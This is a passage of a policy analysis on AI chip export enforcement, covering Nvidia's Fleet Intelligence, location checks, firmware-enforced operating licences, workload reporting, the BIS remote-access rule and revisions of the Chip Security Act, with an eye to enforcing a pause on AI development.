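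On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, must use Fleet Intelligence to show which chips they have and where (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 2026). The records will be used in BIS audits, which makes the service part of export enforcement. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting restricted chips into China and presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect them, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*.

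The requirement puts pressure on the companies with the most chips to hide, but its scope is narrow. The buyer in the March 2026 case ordered servers as if for its own use, so it might not have counted as a cloud company. According to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, Nvidia has not said what it will do if a customer refuses to install the agent or quietly removes it. The obvious penalty would be refusing to sell that customer more chips, but this would not deter a shell company that planned to disappear after one order.

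Customers can download their inventory as a CSV file, which anyone can edit, so BIS would need to get the data directly from Nvidia's servers. Customers can also set how long the service keeps their data, and the default is 365 days. The March 2026 indictment covered servers sold in 2024. Under that default, their first records would have expired by the time of the indictment unless Nvidia kept its own copy.

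### Which way the signature runs

Fleet Intelligence and the proposed timing checks rely on a secret key stored on the chip, and an outside party does the checking. An operating licence needs these roles reversed, with an authority holding the secret key and the chip checking the licence.

The toy RSA keys, with 7 as the secret number and 33 and 3 as the public ones, show how a location check differs from an operating licence. In a location check, the GPU holds 7. The landmark server sends it 4, the GPU returns the signature 16, and the server uses 33 and 3 to confirm it. For an operating licence, the authority holds 7. It sends the GPU the number 4, which might stand for "may run until 30 June", and the signature 16. The GPU uses 33 and 3 to confirm that the permission is genuine.

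A GPU equipped only for location checks has no copy of the authority's public key (33 and 3), so it could not tell a real permission from a forged one. Its own device key does not help, because that key signs the chip's messages and has no mathematical connection to the authority's. Chips already check one kind of incoming signature, made with the manufacturer's firmware key, but that check only shows whether software comes from Nvidia, not whether the chip may run today.

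A location check also works without the trusted clock that an operating licence needs, because the landmark server does the timing.

The Fleet Intelligence agent runs on the host computer, which the customer controls, and it only reads data. That is enough for an audit, because a missing agent is a warning sign. An operating licence could not depend on a program the customer can delete, so its check would have to run in the chip's firmware.

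Some of the work would carry over to compute licences. An issuer of Foster's chip-specific licences could use the device keys and the inventory. Buterin's design would use only the inventory, to guide its inspectors. Chips that regularly report to a remote service over the internet could also receive licence renewals over the same connection. Landmark servers could pass licences on too, but so could any ordinary server.

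The institutions behind attestation would be harder to reuse for a pause than the hardware. Nvidia runs the service that checks its own chips and supplies the reference values for their firmware. Intel's rival service can verify Nvidia GPUs, but according to Intel, even its local version relies on Nvidia for those values and for the status of the chips' certificates. BIS may be content to trust Nvidia about its own chips, but a Chinese inspector verifying a pause in American data centres would want a way to check the chips that did not depend on an American company.

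Regular contact would also have to become far more reliable. Suppose 1% of 100,000 GPUs fail to connect in a given week because of faulty cables or firewall settings. Location checks would put those 1,000 GPUs on a list for someone to phone about, while weekly licences with no grace period would shut them down. Operators would at least learn from location checks how often connections fail, and would have a reason to fix them.

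Geofencing, a location check that limits what a chip does outside a set area, would come much closer to a licence. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists it among the main approaches to chip location. A chip could enforce a geofence by doing the timing itself. It would send a random number to a landmark server, the server would sign it, and the chip would check the signature and measure the delay. If no approved server replied quickly enough, the chip would refuse to run.

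This reverses the direction of signing. The chip would contain the landmark servers' public keys, a timer that its owner could not alter, and code that can stop the chip from running. These are most of the parts that an ordinary location check leaves out. Whoever controlled the landmark servers could impose a pause by switching them off. BIS does not need this version to find smuggled chips, since a chip that signs and reports already gives inspectors a location to compare with the licence. Lawmakers would therefore have to ask for the reversed check deliberately.

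## The firmware that would check a licence

Depending on its firmware, the same AI chip could report its location or refuse to run without a licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), by the compute security specialist James Petrie, describes a design for firmware that requires a licence. Petrie thought manufacturers could deliver it as an update within a year, even to chips they had already sold. They haven't done so, and later researchers have been more doubtful about what attacks such firmware could withstand.

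In January 2024, researchers at two American think tanks, the RAND Corporation and the Center for a New American Security, proposed offline licensing in general terms. In April, Petrie described the simplest version he could, in enough detail for readers to follow what the chip would do.

### How a chip would use up a licence

Each licence is a small file that lists the identity of one chip, a serial number, and the number of clock cycles the licence allows. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a processor. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, about the speed of an H100, would use up in just under seven days.

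The regulator signs the file with its licence key and the owner loads it onto the chip. Suppose chip 4471 has used licences up to number 12, and its owner now supplies number 13:

1. The chip starts up and checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, as it does today.
2. The firmware checks that the licence names chip 4471, that 13 is higher than the last number used, that the allowance is a sensible figure, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key. The manufacturer has put that public key inside the firmware.
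3. The chip records licence 13 as used and adds its cycles to a meter.
4. The chip works normally while the meter counts down.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for licence 14. If there isn't one, it returns an error message and does no more computing.

An operator could put off Foster's start-up check by never restarting the chip, but this would not put off the meter's check, because the meter runs while the chip is working.

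Counting cycles avoids the need for a trusted clock, but owners can still save up licences, as is usual with running-time counters. Ten of Petrie's example licences would keep a chip running for nearly ten weeks after the regulator stopped signing new ones. Petrie proposes that the regulator require a signed statement from each chip, showing that it has used its earlier licences, before issuing more.

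He also described a version in which the chip, at start-up, generates a request containing a random number. The owner sends the request to the regulator, which signs it if the chip is on its approved list. The chip checks that the reply matches its request, runs for a set number of operations and then generates a new request. The random number prevents old replies from being reused, as it does in a location check.

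This second version suits a pause better, because owners could not stockpile replies to requests their chips had not yet made. But each chip would need a reply from the regulator every time it started. After a power cut at a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, all of them would need new replies before they could do any work. The first version can avoid this if each chip keeps a few spare licences in its memory.

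### What the hardware must already provide

Petrie's firmware depends on three security features that manufacturers have to build into the chip. The first is firmware verification, the signature check in secure boot. Without it, an owner could install firmware that had no licence check.

The second, rollback protection, stops an owner from returning to old firmware, which also has a genuine signature. Suppose version 7 is the first to check licences. Without this protection, an owner could go back to version 6 and avoid the check. The chip therefore stores the lowest version number it will accept, and that number can only go up. Once it is 7, the chip rejects version 6.

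The number has to rise again whenever the manufacturer repairs a flaw. If version 7 had a mistake that let chips run without a licence, version 8 could correct it, but an owner who wanted to exploit the mistake would stay on version 7. The regulator could refuse licences to chips that had not moved to version 8, but this would have little effect on an owner whose chips no longer needed licences. Petrie therefore wanted thorough testing before every release.

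The third feature is secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off and prevents the owner from rewriting them. The chip would use it to store its identity and a record of used licences. If the owner could erase that record, they could reuse old licences.

One form of such memory is a row of microscopic fuses, which a chip can burn but never restore. Petrie guessed that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If it had 100 and burned one for each licence, weekly licences would use them all in less than two years, and six-monthly ones in 50 years. In Petrie's design, a chip also loses the rest of its current licence when it powers off, so each restart uses another fuse. A chip that powered off once a month would run out in about eight years, even if each licence lasted six months.

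Petrie suggested larger allowances to save fuses. But longer licences would delay a pause, so a chip with few spare fuses would suit export enforcement better than a pause. The version with random requests avoids this problem because the chip does not need a permanent record of old licences.

Petrie's evidence that an existing chip had all three features was a short passage in Nvidia's product brief for a version of the H100. It lists secure boot and rollback protection, and Petrie inferred that the chip must have secure memory to store its lowest acceptable version number. The brief does not give the amount of spare memory. He estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six, but called these figures rough because chipmakers publish so little about their designs.

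### Updating chips that companies already own

For new chips, the manufacturer could install the firmware in the factory and set the lowest version the chip will accept before shipping. Updating chips already in use is harder because the owner has to cooperate. Petrie's first choice was a law compelling owners to update. Failing that, manufacturers could make the update a condition of the warranty, or BIS could make it a condition of its "presumption of approval", under which it expects to grant a buyer's export licence applications. Each chip would then send a signed statement that it had the new firmware and would no longer accept the old one.

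These incentives would work on companies that want to buy more chips and have broken ones repaired. A buyer of smuggled GPUs in Shenzhen has no warranty and can't legally order more, so they would leave the old firmware in place. The update would do little about chips that have already been smuggled, but it could stop a chip if the new firmware was installed before the chip went missing.

Updating old chips would help more with a pause, because most of them belong to legitimate companies. If the world's computing power doubled each year, updating half of the old chips at the start would cut the wait for 90% coverage from three years and four months to two years and four months. Updating 90% of them would remove the wait, but the remaining 10% would include the chips of anyone who expected to ignore a pause.

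Manufacturers would need a reason to write the firmware. Petrie thought they might if licensed chips could go to customers whom export controls otherwise exclude. He wanted independent researchers to attack the design before its release, because manufacturers would want to keep costs down and avoid inconveniencing customers.

### The software that export compliance is producing

A GPU still works if the customer deletes Fleet Intelligence, the program that Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud companies to run, but it will not start without signed firmware. The customer can avoid a particular firmware version by running an earlier one, unless the chip no longer accepts earlier versions.

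Between the two lies firmware that would answer location checks. IAPS proposed an update in August 2026 that would give each chip a secret key, store the key securely and connect it to landmark servers. The three kinds of software compare as follows:

| | Monitoring program | Firmware for location checks | Firmware for licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Host computer | Chip | Chip |
| If the owner removes it or ignores it | Reports stop and the chip keeps working | Replies stop and the chip keeps working | The chip stops |
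| What it needs from outside | A connection to Nvidia | Landmark servers | A new licence before the old one runs out |
| Stage in December 2026 | In use on more than 100,000 GPUs | Early prototype of the timing check on H100s | Published designs |

The second column would help with the third. A manufacturer that had sent a compliance update to customers worldwide would know how many installed it, how long they took and how to prove installation. The secure storage for the location key might also have room for used licence numbers. But the firmware would still lack a regulator's public key, a meter and code to halt the chip. IAPS says its mechanisms detect violations and leave enforcement to officials. It hopes export controls will serve as a test for monitoring future international agreements on AI, which is a more modest aim than using them to build an off-switch.

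Congress has not asked for more than a way to locate chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes that the Chip Security Act would let officials find a diverted chip but not disable it. The committee text that Rehman quotes allows the required mechanism to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, so the Commerce Department could accept a program like Nvidia's. Senator Elizabeth Warren, whom Eastland quotes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, wants exported chips "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", which would not require a way to disable them.

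Manufacturers' assurances concern tracking too. According to Newsroom America, Foster said that Nvidia's representatives responded to the Act's tracking requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this" in private technical talks. They put nothing in writing, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the same requirements untested and potentially infeasible. Even if Foster's account is right, it doesn't show whether Nvidia thinks it could write firmware that enforces licences.

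Export compliance is therefore mainly producing the first kind of software, which is the least useful for a pause. If Commerce required a location check inside the firmware, compliance software would move closer to licences, and that would matter more for a pause than how many chips Fleet Intelligence covers.

### Whom could the firmware stop?

Petrie expected his design to make workarounds unreliable or very expensive, but not to be fully secure. That may be enough against a smuggler, but a pause has to bind governments, which have their own laboratories and would control many of the chips.

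Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered that harder case. They asked how the United States and China might check each other's compliance with an agreement, and assumed that a well-funded state would try to cheat. They concluded that firmware licences on current chips were "very unlikely to be secure against state actors". They also doubted that the H100's rollback protection, one of the three features Petrie relied on, was strong enough, and thought that new chips might be necessary.

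They rated the idea's feasibility as medium, estimated one to three years of work, and suggested combining it with seals or security cameras that would reveal tampering. These judgements about the H100's defences are informed opinions based on published research and conversations with experts, not results from attacking the chip.

Inspectors with cameras inside a data centre could also watch the operator unplug the chips, which Scher and Thiergart list as another way to shut them down. With a licence, though, the chips would stop even if the operator did nothing. An operator who wanted to continue would have to tamper with thousands of machines in view of the cameras.

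Even strong supporters of licensing accept the weakness. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing as a "controllable pause button" that governments or international bodies could use after the hardware is sold. Under its proposal, a chip could do a limited number of calculations before its owner had to renew the licence. But it concedes that a firmware version, though relatively quick to build, might not resist tampering by well-resourced actors.

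Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, published the most recent broad comparison, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, in 2026. It rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware by how close each is to use. It rates location checks in software as "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research. It rates off-switches, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licensing as requiring research and development, a category for ideas that are plausible on paper but have no working prototype.

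Ansari did not rate Petrie's firmware separately. The nearest entry covers signed, expiring permissions, which Ansari considered near-term if they used the security features that AI chips already have for cloud customers. Making them withstand a hostile state would require research. Ansari took the ratings from published work, so a private prototype at a chipmaker would not have counted. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

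Ansari also distinguished three kinds of opponent. A company trying to avoid fees or reports would mostly look for software flaws, and signed firmware can prevent much of this kind of attack. A well-funded group outside government might attack some chips physically. A state could defeat almost any individual chip, but Ansari thinks doing so thousands of times is economically implausible.

That depends on how long each chip takes, which Ansari does not estimate. Suppose a government assigned 1,000 technicians to free 100,000 GPUs from their licences. If each technician could convert one chip a day, they would finish in 100 working days, or about five months. If each chip took a working week, they would need about two years, which is as long as the longest pause Buterin has proposed. So a defence that could not stop a state might still delay it usefully, if the work did not start before the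 pause. A firmware flaw would remove that delay, because the government could exploit it on every chip that had it.

### A commercial precedent

Companies already sell processors whose functions depend on a licence. Intel On Demand lets customers pay to switch on features already built into some Intel server processors. According to Ansari, RAND's researchers compared it with their own offline licensing scheme, in which a GPU without a current licence would fall to 1% of its normal performance.

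Intel's product is good evidence that a processor in a customer's building can check a permission and change what it does. It is weaker evidence that customers would accept a check on everything the processor does, or be unable to defeat it, because an Intel customer who does not pay loses some optional features, while the owner of a frontier data centre in a pause would lose the use of equipment worth billions of dollars.

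RAND's 1% fallback has a practical advantage over Petrie's complete stop because operators could still save their work and move essential services elsewhere. Throttling every AI chip in the world to 1% would cut computing power by 99%, the top of the range that Buterin wants. But 100,000 throttled GPUs would still have the power of 1,000 normal ones, so a pause that used this fallback would have to account for the remaining computing power.

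### The off-switch as a target

Security specialists object that a chip designed to refuse work gives attackers a new way to stop it working. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a group that also opposes government backdoors in encryption, made this argument against the Chip Security Act. American and allied governments, hospitals and power companies would use the same chips as everyone else, so an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism could disrupt them too. People could die if an attack disabled hospital systems that had no backup. Old chips would keep their flaws after manufacturers moved on to newer designs.

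The precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while leaving the government a way to listen. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, revealed a serious flaw in the access mechanism. Political support collapsed, and only one commercial phone ever contained the chip. The case is a strong warning about official assurances of security. But the flaw let users keep the encryption and shut the government out, so exploiting it is more like an owner escaping a licence check than a stranger switching off somebody else's chips.

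The usual reply is that chips already have a comparable weakness. Petrie notes that anyone who obtained a manufacturer's firmware key, or persuaded an employee to misuse it, could make altered firmware look genuine. That firmware could shut down a chip even without a licensing system, and data centres accept this risk whenever they install an update.

The reply covers only part of the objection. An owner can test a manufacturer's update on a few machines and refuse it if something goes wrong, and a chip without the update keeps running. A licensed chip stops unless its licence is renewed, so an attacker could halt chips without compromising any keys by preventing the regulator from issuing renewals, for instance by taking its servers offline. A bug in the code that halts the chip could also stop it for no reason.

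Someone who stole the regulator's licence key could forge permissions for chips that should have stopped, which would defeat a pause or an export rule, but could not withdraw the permissions of chips that were running properly. The system would therefore need reliable renewals to protect hospitals from a shutdown, and a secret key to protect a pause.

Spare licences would reduce the danger of an interruption but, like longer permissions in Buterin's scheme, would delay a real pause. If every chip held enough to run for three more weeks, an attacker would have to keep the regulator offline for longer than that to stop any of them, but a pause would also start three weeks later.

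## Reporting how chips are used

An authority that wanted to stop AI developers but spare hospitals would need to know what each chip was doing, and neither a location check nor an operating licence gives it that information. People who talk about "monitoring" AI chips often run together three kinds of report:

- A location report gives the place where a chip is.
- A customer report names the company that is renting it.
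- A workload report describes what it is computing, or at least how much.

Suppose a data centre in Johor has 1,000 GPUs. A location report shows that all of them are in Johor. A customer report shows that a Singaporean company rents 600 of them. A workload report shows that those 600 spent all of March on one job. The location report doesn't show whether a Chinese developer is renting the chips, and the customer report doesn't show whether the Singaporean company is training a chatbot or forecasting palm oil prices.

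A chip can sign a message about its location or its work, but it holds no information about who is paying to use it. Only the cloud company's contracts and accounts record that, so a customer report depends on the company's honesty rather than on a device key.

### What the November rule asks for

US export law was long unclear about whether Chinese companies could rent time on AI chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, applies to data centres as well as exporters. A data centre's owner or operator needs a licence if it starts supplying a large volume of computing to restricted customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already served them must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions.

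The restricted customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are on that list with 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a customer with no Chinese owner can also count if it trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

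The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s. An operator can't avoid it by spreading the chips over several sites, because BIS counts data centres together if they work as one networked pool. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. The threshold depends on the size of a cluster, not on how long the customer uses it. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s for a year would stay below it, yet could do as much computing as one that rented 8,400 for a month.

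The rule produces three sets of paperwork:

| Paperwork | Who supplies it | What it covers | Kind of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | The foreign data centre, to the exporter, which keeps the records | Whether restricted companies own or control any of the data centre's customers | Customer |
| Monthly report | The exporter, to BIS, for shipments to American-owned buyers in the five countries with a high smuggling risk | The parties and their parents, destination, product, TPP, quantity and date | Location, at the time of shipment |
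| Exemption filing | The company claiming the exemption, to BIS | Computing that serves only a "commercial recommender system" | Workload |

The monthly report is due on the first business day of the following month, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It shows BIS where chips have gone but not who rents them. Companies keep the customer records, but exporters must be able to produce them. Lawyers differ on what happens if a data centre refuses to share its checks. Holland & Knight reads the rule as presuming that the exporter knows of a restricted use, while National Law Review describes the refusal as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead.

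Companies that apply to sell chips to China under BIS's January 2026 rule must list the intended remote users in China and several other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The rule's text in the Federal Register (2026) also requires the buyer to screen its users to prevent unauthorised remote access.

The exemption is the only part of the November rule that sorts computing by purpose. It covers AI tools that only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as an online shop's recommendation system. A&O Shearman notes that it excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. BIS has therefore had to define which workloads are harmless and which are worrying, as the designers of a selective pause would. But a company claims the exemption by filing information online, which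 does not prove that it did not also use the same GPUs to train a chatbot.

The written conditions of an earlier BIS programme for approved foreign data centres went further. They restricted advanced AI training without authorisation, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. The November rule abolished that programme.

### A law to support the rule

BIS may not have the power to regulate rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency used to advise that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS now calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. It also claims that an older rule already covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing, and advises companies that broke that rule to report themselves.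 Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about past deals contestable.

The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of the doubt by giving the Commerce Department authority over rented computing. The House passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). BIS had argued for the bill, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the agency thought it needed a new law. In early December, several lawmakers wanted to attach this and other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard. If a court struck down the rule before Congress acted, cloud companies would lose one of their main reasons for keeping the customer records.

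### Measuring work without seeing it

Neither the rule nor the bill requires chips to report how they are used. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara and colleagues argue that chips could support verifiable reports of how much computing a training run used and how its cluster was set up, while protecting trade secrets.

A simple version would work as follows:

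1. Each chip counts the operations it performs and the data it exchanges with other chips.
2. Every hour, the firmware signs the totals with the device key and gives the record a number, so that the operator can't alter a record or leave one out unnoticed.
3. The operator groups chips that exchanged a lot of data, since they were probably working on the same job.
4. The operator adds up each group's operations and reports the total with the signed records.

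These records contain no model, prompts or training data. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If 1,000 of them ran at 40% of that speed for 30 days, their records would add up to about 10^24 operations. A regulator that wanted to know about every job above 10^25 operations would expect a report from this operator after about ten months.

The records would still reveal how busy each chip was, which might give a rival clues about how the developer trains its models. The chips can hide this by adding random numbers that cancel out in the total. Suppose three chips did 40, 25 and 35 units of work. They agree on the random numbers 17, −30 and 13, which add up to zero, and report 57, −5 and 48. The regulator learns that the total is 100 but can't work out any chip's share. If the total is also sensitive, the operator could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the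 total is below the limit without disclosing it.

Nobody has shown this working as a complete system on commercial AI chips. The paper by O'Gara and colleagues grew out of a workshop, and much of it is open research questions. Fleet Intelligence relies on a program on the customer's own computer to report how busy each GPU is. A study of workload verification funded by Congress could have provided some groundwork, but lawmakers dropped it from the Chip Security Act.

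Electricity meters are a cruder way to measure chip use, but they don't require new chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them use about 7 megawatts at full load, before cooling. A meter shows roughly how heavily a building's chips are being used but can't separate one customer's job from another's.

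The purpose of a computation is harder to measure than its size. Training a weather model and training a chatbot both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, so counting operations doesn't reveal which is happening. Traffic between chips helps a little to distinguish training from use, because chips training one model exchange data constantly, while chips answering separate questions work in small groups. But developers also train models by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks and learn from the results, and these attempts look much like ordinary use.

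Attestation could settle some cases. A regulator could approve a particular program for reading X-rays, and the chip could sign a hash of the program it was running. If that hash matched the approved program's, the regulator would know that the chip was running the approved program. But every update would need a new approval, and the method is much less useful for general-purpose models, because the same chatbot could summarise patients' notes for a hospital and write code for an AI laboratory.

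### One data centre under three pauses

Suppose a cloud company in Singapore has 10,000 H100s. A hospital group rents 200 to read scans, running 25 copies of its software on eight chips each. A weather service uses 800 for one large forecasting job. Three hundred small firms rent five each. A European AI developer uses the other 7,500 to train a frontier model.

A blanket pause stops all of them and needs no usage reports. Any substantial work on a chip breaks the rules, whoever is renting it, and an inspector could detect a large violation from the electricity meter.

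A pause on large jobs might allow any job that used 100 chips or fewer. A pause with named exemptions might instead allow hospitals and weather services, whatever the size of their jobs. The results would differ:

| Customer | H100s | Blanket pause | Limit of 100 chips per job | Exemption for hospitals and weather services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | 200 | Stops | Runs | Runs |
| Weather service | 800 | Stops | Stops | Runs |
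| Small firms | 1,500 | Stops | Runs | Stops |
| AI developer | 7,500 | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Share of chips running | | 0% | 17% | 10% |

If every data centre had this mix of customers, the size limit would miss Buterin's target of a 90% cut, and the named exemptions would only just meet it.

Developers could also try to cheat under either selective pause. Under the size limit, the developer could divide its 7,500 chips into 75 jobs of 100, each in the name of a different company. Signed records of the traffic between chips would reveal this if the groups exchanged data constantly. If they combined their results only occasionally, the regulator would find it much harder to show that the 75 jobs were really one.

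Under the named exemptions, the developer could pay to use the weather service's chips. At 40% of full speed, those 800 H100s could do about 5 × 10^24 operations in six months. BIS would require a licence for a cluster of that size if its user were Chinese, so it's hard to call the exemption negligible. The authority would need to know the weather service's identity and what it was computing.

Selective pauses would also need individual licences like Foster's, which let an issuer favour its own side. Workload reports would then have a second use, because China would want evidence that American chips with medical licences were reading scans, and a contract naming a hospital would not provide it.

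An authority could avoid much of the measurement by setting aside machines for exempt work. The hospital's eight-chip groups could sit in a separate room with only slow connections between the groups, making it hard to combine them to train a large model. Inspectors could then check the wiring instead of the computing. This arrangement would not help the weather service, whose job needs 800 chips working together.

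### Customer records as a first version

The records that cloud companies keep for export audits would be a useful register of customers but a poor first version of workload classification. In the Singapore example, the checks would show whether a restricted company owned or controlled each customer. The result would be the same for the hospital, the weather service, the small firms and the European developer, although a selective pause has to treat them differently.

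The records could help enforce a size limit. Billing data shows how many chips each customer rents, and a customer renting five chips can't be running a job on 1,000 of them in the same data centre. The ownership checks might also reveal that one developer was behind the 75 companies. BIS already expects data centres to identify the parent companies behind subsidiaries, and the same skill would be directly useful in a pause.

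However, the records would often leave out the developers that matter most to a pause. The rule governs exports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't require these records from an American data centre that bought its chips domestically. A developer that owns its data centre is its own customer, so its records would show nothing useful about its work. Paper records are also easy to falsify, and the alleged conspirators in the March 2026 smuggling case were willing to build thousands of fake servers.

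BIS could bring the records closer to what a pause needs by asking each data centre for the largest linked cluster that any customer used, and for how long. Operators could supply this from their scheduling systems, without new chips, and signed counts could later replace their figures. The reports would also help export enforcement by exposing a customer who stays just below the threshold for a year. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

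## What the Chip Security Act requires and which chips it reaches

The Chip Security Act has come close to becoming law, but it has lost most of the parts that would help with a pause. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with seven co-sponsors, including Foster. That version required location checks on exported chips and ordered a study of ways to change how smuggled chips work. Huizenga's June 2026 version lets the Commerce Department accept an inspector's visit or a company's written assurance instead.

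### From location checks to written assurances

The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on AI chips before export. It also required Commerce to examine additional mechanisms by the end of the first year, including workload verification and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Slowing down a smuggled chip or switching it off would fit that description.

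If Commerce decided after the study that a mechanism was appropriate, the bill obliged the department to require that mechanism on exported chips within two years. Operating licences could therefore have become compulsory on those chips without another vote in Congress.

Lawmakers then rewrote the bill several times. A substitute dated 15 July 2025 counted on-site audits as a security mechanism and added a clause about kill switches (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The late-August text still called for a mechanism that "permits location verification" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). By March 2026, the committee's version required only reliable verification of whether someone had illegally diverted the chip.

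Huizenga's June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), keeps that looser standard and lists what would meet it:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the buyer has permission to keep the chips
- periodic written assurances that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company or another company that Commerce considers reliable
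- timing checks with a landmark server
- any other method that gives Commerce "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a country such as China

The amendment's "attestations" are written assurances signed by a company, not by a chip. An American cloud company with a data centre in Johor, for example, could send Commerce a signed inventory twice a year and show that it keeps secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Its GPUs would need no new key or firmware. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so a Malaysian-owned data centre might have to run timing checks on identical GPUs.

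The main differences between the first bill and the June amendment are:

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location verification on the chip | Any mechanism that reliably shows whether the chip has gone to a forbidden country |
| Deadline for the basic requirement | 180 days | One year |
| Purposes of later mechanisms | Include preventing and hindering unauthorised use | Include detecting diversion |
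| Commerce's power to add them | Must require any that it finds appropriate | May require them |
| Studies | Workload verification, changes to smuggled chips, protection against tampering | Protection against tampering, and other methods that Commerce chooses |
| Register of chips and users | Optional, with information from holders of export licences | Optional, with information from anyone in the supply chain |
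| Kill switches and geofencing | No mention | No duty to require them |

Commerce could still choose timing checks. The amendment tells it to recommend cost-effective mechanisms, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September that timing checks were the cheapest option in the bill, according to Infobae. They are also the hardest to evade. But the requirement applies only "to the extent consistent with" Commerce's recommendations, so if Commerce recommended only audits, it would not have to require anything more. The committee's March text set a stricter standard, "to the maximum extent practicable".

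The March 2026 smuggling case exposed a weakness in audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that "periodic" does not mean random. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move things before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors visit at short notice. A pause would need surprise visits too, so an inspectorate used to scheduled audits would have to change how it works.

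The register is the most useful part of the amendment for a pause, because it would give inspectors a list of chips to work from whichever kind of licence the pause used. Commerce may record the location and current end-user of every covered chip, and may demand information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards or distributes the chips. The 2025 bill let it demand information only from holders of export licences.

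Other governments might never see that register. The amendment applies the confidentiality rules of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on export controls, and those rules let Commerce withhold much of the information it collects. China could not use the register to check American compliance unless the US shared it, and even then the register would not include chips in American data centres.

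A study requirement still in the Chip Security Act directs Commerce to estimate what it would cost to tamper with chips "at-scale" or get around their security mechanisms. The estimate would also help in assessing Ansari's argument that even a state could not afford to defeat thousands of chips, which depends on that cost. Ansari gave no figure for it.

If the president signed the Act on 20 December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress on possible mechanisms by 18 July 2027, propose regulations by 16 September and issue a final rule by 20 December 2027. Its first review of possible enhancements would be due in December 2028, and it could then take two more years to require any of them. Rehman considers these periods far too long, but notes that Commerce could act sooner.

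### Whether the Act forbids kill switches

The amendment contains rules of construction, which are instructions for interpreting the rest of the text. One bars reading the section as directing the Secretary of Commerce to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Operating licences are such a mechanism, since a chip without a valid licence would stop working. Similar rules cover location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, and chips in the United States.

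The word "direct" matters because saying that a provision does not direct an action does not forbid that action. The amendment neither prohibits the Secretary from requiring kill switches nor states that nothing in the section authorises them. The Secretary would have no duty to require operating licences, but might have the power to do so if another provision granted it.

The provision on enhancements is the most likely basis for requiring licence checks. It lets the Secretary require "enhanced chip security mechanisms" on exported chips after a review. The review may cover any method the Secretary thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, which a licence check does by definition.

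The counter-argument is stronger than the wording of the kill-switch rule alone suggests. Enhancements are supposed to improve the basic mechanisms, which exist to verify whether someone has diverted a chip, and stopping the chip doesn't help verify that. The 2025 bill listed preventing and hindering unauthorised use among the purposes of later mechanisms, while the amendment lists detecting diversion. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that Congress considered off-switches and removed them.

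That manufacturer would have trouble challenging the Secretary in court, because the amendment adopts a provision of the 2018 Act that exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual procedures for suing a federal agency. The Secretary might therefore be able to apply the broader reading even if the narrower one is better law.

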